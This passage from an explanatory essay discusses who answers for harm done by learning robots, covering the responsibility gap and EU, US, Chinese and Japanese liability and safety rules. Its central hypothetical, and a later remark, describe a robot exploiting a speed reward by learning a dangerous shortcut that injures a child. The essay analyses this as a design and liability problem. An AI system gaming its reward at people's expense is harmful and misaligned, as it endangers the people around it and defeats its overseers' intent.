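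The right to refuse unsafe work is the hardest to secure. American rules protect workers from punishment for refusing only if, broadly, they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no time to call an inspector and, where possible, have asked the employer to fix the danger. European law protects people who leave their posts in serious and imminent danger. A worker beside a learning robot may meet neither standard if all she knows is that it moved strangely twice after an update. She should be able to step away on full pay until someone competent has checked the robot, even if the check finds nothing wrong.

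## Who answers for harm done by a robot that has learned?

Suppose a robot begins to move strangely after an update and breaks the worker's arm before she steps away. She needs somebody to pay for her treatment and lost wages, and she may also want somebody to blame. These are separate questions, and a robot's ability to learn makes blame much harder to settle than payment.

### The responsibility gap

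Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that there are things learning machines do for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for something only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for the results while it behaves as described. If it behaves differently, the manufacturer answers.
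3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works. Its maker cannot read what a neural network has stored, the surroundings increasingly shape what the machine does, and it has to make mistakes in order to improve.
4. Supervision often cannot restore control, because the machine reacts too fast, knows more than the supervisor, or works where a supervisor would cost too much.
5. Neither the maker nor the operator then has enough control, so blaming either would be unjust.

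Matthias adds that society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as traffic control. Society therefore needs a new way of assigning responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is based on AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which could learn new ways of walking. He imagines an improved version that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. Sony did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on.

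### A shortcut over a chair

Suppose the table-clearing robot keeps learning in a customer's home, with a small reward for finishing early. At first it carries plates around the back of a chair. After three weeks it has learned to swing them over the seat, which saves two seconds a plate. The chair is usually empty, but one evening a four-year-old climbs onto it and a plate hits her in the face.

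The developer can truthfully say that no engineer wrote or tested that movement, and that the robot learned it in response to the layout of one kitchen. The parents can say that they followed the manual. Yet the developer would clearly be responsible if an engineer had programmed the same swing, and it would be odd if a company could escape that responsibility by writing a program that finds dangerous movements on its own.

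The developer did control the earlier decisions to let the policy change in a family's home, reward speed and leave the arm fast enough to injure someone. Matthias took his idea of control from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who accept that responsibility can be traced back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he could have chosen not to drink before driving. In the same way, the developer answers for the swing because it chose to release a robot that could learn to make it.

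This reply works only if the developer could have foreseen the danger when it made those choices. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical foresight because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out an error by one of them. But that sets the standard too high. We would blame a company that stored fireworks beside a school for a fire there, even if it could not have known which spark would start it. Suppose each of 10,000 robots learns one dangerous shortcut every ten years. The developer should then expect about 1,000 dangerous shortcuts a year, or nearly three a day, even though it cannot predict which homes they will occur in.

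Matthias concedes in another footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it may be the main one for the injured child, since the arm reached her kitchen through that sale.

His claim about supervision is right in many cases, but it supports a different conclusion. If nobody can supervise a robot well enough, the developer can keep it out of homes and can limit the arm's speed, which works even if nobody understands the policy. The claim that society cannot do without learning machines is plausible for traffic control but not for clearing tables, which people can do themselves until the robot is safer.

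### What is left of the gap

Another developer might freeze the policy, limit the arm's speed and test each update carefully, and the robot could still injure someone in a way that nobody had reason to expect. In that case, perhaps nobody is to blame. This already happens with ordinary accidents, and society bears the loss. Matthias accepts, for example, that nobody is to blame when a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm.

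An injured person should not have to bear the loss alone, though, and compensation does not require blame. This is easy to miss in Matthias, who mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together. In many places a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. A robot maker is well placed to pay in the same way because it can spread the cost across its robots. If 10,000 robots cause five injuries a year at €100,000 each, compensation costs €50 per robot per year.

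A more practical danger is that blame falls on the wrong person. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system she barely controlled. Uber reached a settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash in Tempe. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame, but she had not designed the braking delay. A remote operator who watches 50 robots from Manila would be in a similar position.

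### Europe's new product liability rules

Since 1985, European law has required compensation for harm caused by defective products, whether or not anyone was at fault. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends this approach to software. It covers products that a company first places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive continued to cover only products from before that day, so neither directive would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

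The directive also covers free products if the company supplies or uses them commercially, so a developer cannot avoid it by lending a robot to a family.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the girl's family has to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a court must take into account "any ability to continue to learn" after the sale. The directive's introductory paragraphs add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Matthias argues that such unpredictability excuses the maker, but under the directive it counts against the maker.

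A learning robot that hurts someone isn't automatically defective, but a household robot that swings plates over chairs at head height probably is. A warning in the manual would not protect the manufacturer from liability, because the court has to consider how children foreseeably behave. The terms of sale cannot exclude liability to the injured person either.

The manufacturer might try three defences:

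- *The robot was safe when we sold it.* A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect arose later. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and a company keeps control as long as it can send updates.
- *Nobody could have known.* The manufacturer must prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Its own engineers' ignorance is not enough. Researchers have published many examples of robots that exploit a badly chosen reward, so the defence should fail here.
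- *The family encouraged it.* If the parents praised the robot for being quick, this should not reduce what the manufacturer owes their daughter. A court can reduce compensation for the injured person's own fault, but a four-year-old is hardly at fault for climbing onto a chair.

The "nobody could have known" defence keeps something like Matthias's gap in law. If a robot fails in a way that nobody could have discovered beforehand, the victim may get nothing. Member states can remove the defence under certain conditions, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. They should consider doing so for learning robots in homes, because the company has chosen to develop its product at the limits of current knowledge.

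Without help, a family would find it almost impossible to prove a defect in a policy with billions of adjustable numbers. The European Union's directive allows a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company does not comply. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, the family needs to show only that a defect is likely, and the company can then try to prove otherwise.

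The directive does not cover every harm. A leak of images from the robot's camera would not by itself justify a claim under the directive, though it might under privacy law. If a remote operator swung the arm by mistake, it may be unclear whether the robot was defective, and the family might have to sue the operator's employer for negligence instead.

A right to compensation is also worth little if the company has no money. Aldebaran, the French maker of the humanoid Pepper, went into receivership in 2025, and many younger robot companies have yet to make a profit. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, but they don't have to. Requiring liability insurance before a learning robot enters a home would be simpler.

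### Limits on "self-evolving" machines

Liability law mostly works after someone has been hurt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets conditions that a machine must meet before anyone uses it. It applies from 20 January 2027 and contains special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour".

The control system must keep such a machine within its "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer defines that space, so this requirement would not have prevented the swing over the chair if the manufacturer had included the whole kitchen. A useful definition would exclude the area above the seats, or allow the arm there only at low speed.

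The machine must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and keep it available for a year. Records of safety software versions and of interventions must be kept for five years. These records exist to show the authorities that the machine complies, so an injured family would have to ask a court for them. Because they concern the safety system, they might show that the robot failed to detect the girl, but not why the policy had started to swing plates over the chair. If the robot lacks logging that the law requires, a court will presume that it was defective.

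Finally, somebody must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Perlo and colleagues ask what this means for a robot that works by itself. Correction could mean changing the robot's movements as they happen or sending it a new policy the following week. The Regulation also doesn't specify who has to watch for problems.

Some of the more general requirements may be just as useful. The manufacturer has to fix the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the robot nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. This makes it a legal requirement to keep fixed safety limits separate from the learned policy. The risk assessment must also cover hazards that can be foreseen from how the manufacturer intends the machine to evolve. Designers should avoid monitoring tasks that demand long concentration,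 which would include watching a robot that rarely fails.

An emergency stop may trigger protective movements, so a humanoid can squat before it loses power.

In most cases the manufacturer can check its own machine. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an independent assessor, two of which involve self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function. A learned policy that only moves plates therefore doesn't need an assessor if a conventional computer handles the emergency stops, but a person detector that keeps learning does. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep their safety systems simple, but it also means no outsider has to examine the policy.

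The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could claim that a frozen policy that engineers replace once a month does not evolve by itself. Over a year, the robot's behaviour could still change as much as that of a robot that updates itself. A change also counts as a "substantial modification" only if, among other things, the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it, so a manufacturer that publishes a schedule of updates may avoid a fresh assessment. Regulators should close this loophole by assessing how much the behaviour changes rather than who changes it.

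A bigger gap concerns homes. The Regulation excludes household appliances that the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules already cover, and a robot with wifi is radio equipment. If authorities treat a table-clearing robot as a household appliance, the Regulation's rules on movement and records will not apply to it. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, would fill part of the gap. Under it, safety assessments must take account of a product's learning functions, but it sets no comparable limits on them. A humanoid working behind a barrier in a factory could therefore face stricter rules than one in a home with young children.

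Laboratory robots are also exempt if a developer specially designed them for research and uses them in the laboratory temporarily. A developer that moves one into a borrowed kitchen can no longer rely on this exemption. It also cannot wait for official technical standards. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to assess risks using existing technical standards, and to take account of the current state of science to reduce their liability.

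### Testing under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains rules that look well suited to releasing a learning robot. A developer that wants to test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions must get the national authority to approve its plan, although in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it once by another six. Participants must give informed consent, and can withdraw without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it unannounced. The developer remains liable for any damage the test causes.

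The Act also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. That makes sense for a program that ranks job applicants, but a person can disregard a robot's decision to swing its arm only before the arm hits her, and no one can reverse an injury it causes. The rule would prohibit most physical trials if read strictly, but would require only a stop button if read leniently.

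However, few robots fall under these testing rules. The Act applied them to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and recognising emotions. They would cover a robot that assesses workers' performance, but not one that only clears tables. A separate part of the Act deals with AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. It divides those laws into Section A, where the Act's duties for high-risk AI apply directly, and Section B, where almost none do.

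A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and delayed important duties for high-risk AI. It also amended the Machinery Regulation, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes.

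| EU law | Humanoid in a factory | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Covers injuries to workers and visitors | Covers injuries to family and guests |
| Machinery Regulation | Limits movement and requires records | May not apply to a household appliance |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Mostly does not apply | Fills some of the gaps in other laws |
| AI Act's testing rules | Apply to listed uses, such as assessing workers | Apply to listed uses, such as recognising emotions |

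The move has a sensible purpose, since one set of rules is easier to follow than two. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation created tangled requirements. But the Machinery Regulation covers the design of safe machines and has no equivalent of the rules on consent, withdrawal and time limits. Robot developers can adopt those rules voluntarily, but the EU should make them compulsory for trials in homes.

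### The United States

American law treats harm done by robots differently depending on where it happens. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has no standard specifically for robots and relies largely on employers' general duty to remove recognised hazards. A worker whose arm is broken by a robot can usually claim workers' compensation without proving fault. In exchange, she generally cannot sue her employer, but she can sue the robot's manufacturer.

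The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of home robots but does not approve them before they go on sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the commission within 24 hours. The president removed three of the commission's five members in 2025, which left it less able to take on unfamiliar products.

Compensation for the girl on the chair would depend on state law. In many states, her family would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. That should be easy here, because a slower arm or a frozen policy would have prevented the injury. It would be harder if the robot could not do its job without the dangerous feature. Courts have not settled how to treat a defect that developed through learning after the sale, so courts in different states could rule differently on the same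 robot.

States also decide which robots may use the pavement. Virginia passed the first law on delivery robots in 2017. Pennsylvania allows them to weigh 550 pounds (250 kg) without their load and to travel at 12 miles an hour where people walk. At that weight and speed, a robot has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, nearly six times what an 80 kg humanoid releases when it falls. Such limits make it clear what companies may do, but they allow far more energy than a robot should have while it is still learning around pedestrians.

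### China and Japan

China is setting up a register that gives individual humanoid robots an identity code. The code could help an injured passer-by find the company responsible and help officials recall a faulty model. For a learning robot, the code would also need to link to a record of its policy versions. The industry ministry has proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids, but they are not yet in force.

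Chinese law already makes producers liable for defective products and requires them to issue warnings or recalls if they discover a defect after the sale. Perlo and colleagues point to Chinese rules on software updates for cars, which officials introduced partly because an update can conceal a defect. The same rules would suit robots, because a manufacturer could otherwise replace the robot's policy overnight after an injury and leave investigators with a machine that no longer makes the dangerous movement.

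Japan created the first special zone for testing robots in Fukuoka in 2003 (Weng et al., 2015). Between 2004 and 2007, researchers from Waseda University tested two-legged robots on public roads there. Other zones followed, including one in Tsukuba. A zone lets the authorities relax particular rules in a limited area and see what happens before they change the law for the whole country.

Since April 2023, ordinary Japanese law has let companies run small, remotely operated delivery robots on pavements at up to 6 km/h after notifying the local authorities. A 100 kg robot at that speed carries about 140 joules, a small fraction of what Pennsylvania allows. Japan's rules were designed for small vehicles, so a walking humanoid would probably still need special permission.

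Trial zones are the best of these national ideas, since they let a developer learn from real streets while limiting how many people its robots can hurt. But the people who live in the zone bear the risk for everyone else. They should be able to object, and someone other than the developer should publish the results.

### What Perlo and colleagues want to change

Perlo and colleagues reviewed American, European and British policy and concluded that no country they studied has a suitable process for certifying robots that can move between homes, shops and schools. Existing product laboratories test materials and locking mechanisms, and the researchers think it unrealistic to expect them to evaluate a robot's AI as well. It is also unclear which regulator should be in charge.

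One proposal is for national bodies to require robots to pass safety tests before the public can use them. Each robot would come with a document that explains what data its developer used to train it, how it performed in the tests and where it may work. The tests would be stricter and more numerous for riskier robots, so a driverless limousine would need to pass more of them than a toy. This plan suits robots that are ready for deployment, but it is less suitable for a robot still in release, because the robot's policy keeps changing and the certificate would soon be out of date. For such a robot, it makes more sense to certify the brakes, the force limits and the developer's process for approving updates.

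Good tests are scarce. Perlo and colleagues note that developers cannot test every situation a robot will meet and so increasingly rely on statistics and repeated demonstrations of safe behaviour. A certificate should state how much evidence supports it, because a robot could have passed ten trials or ten thousand.

The researchers also propose that robots carry black boxes that save sensor data, and if possible the robot's reasoning, from the minutes before an accident. They admit that this creates a privacy risk. One solution is to overwrite the recordings every few minutes and keep them only after a hard contact or an emergency stop. An investigator could then see the girl on the chair without the robot having stored footage of the family's other dinners.

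Perlo and colleagues ask whether liability for an injury should fall on the person who gave the robot its last instruction, the software developer or the manufacturer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids this uncertainty by naming one company, the authorised self-driving entity, that stands in for the driver. Robots could have the same arrangement. The victim would claim from the named company, which could later recover money from a supplier whose part had failed.

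Europe's new directive already settles some questions of liability. A manufacturer that fails to provide a necessary safety update can be liable for the resulting harm, and so can the maker of a defective component, including software. An injured person can generally claim the full amount from any one of the liable companies.

Perlo and colleagues also worry that strict product liability could deter companies from building useful robots, and evidence from medical implants supports this concern. Galasso and Luo (2022) studied American companies that supplied the polymers used in implants. After the suppliers' risk of being sued rose sharply, innovation in implants fell substantially. A chip or software company might likewise refuse to sell to robot makers if one accident could cost it more than it earns from the whole industry. Requiring insurance and making a single named company liable would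 reduce this danger without leaving victims unpaid.

### Do early rules favour large companies?

Strict rules can hurt a small company more than a large one because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a safety assessment costs $500,000. That is $25,000 per robot for a start-up with 20 robots, more than 1X charges for a Neo, but only $50 per robot for a company with 10,000. If every weekly update needed a new assessment, the assessments would cost $26 million a year, and even a large company might stop releasing safety improvements.

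Medical devices provide some evidence that this is a real problem. Stern (2017) found that the first company to seek United States approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 34% longer for it than the next entrant did, and that small firms were less likely to be first. Rules that delay small trials could also leave developers with worse evidence, making a later large release riskier.

But Stern also found that approval took much less time once the regulator had published clear guidelines, and that the novelty of the technology made little difference. Vague rules can therefore harm a newcomer more than demanding ones do, because a large company can afford lawyers to interpret them. Having no rules also hurts small companies. A hospital or warehouse that cannot judge a robot's safety will tend to buy from a well-known company, and a serious accident caused by one careless company may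 frighten customers away from all of them.

The rules should therefore become stricter as the danger increases. A company that wants to try ten slow, light robots in the homes of consenting adults might only have to notify a regulator, buy insurance, keep records and name the person who can stop the trial. It would need an independent assessment before using stronger arms, working near children or releasing hundreds of robots. Public test sites could offer small companies this assessment at a reduced price. A start-up that cannot afford insurance for ten slow robots should not test them in other people's homes, because the families would bear the uninsured risk.
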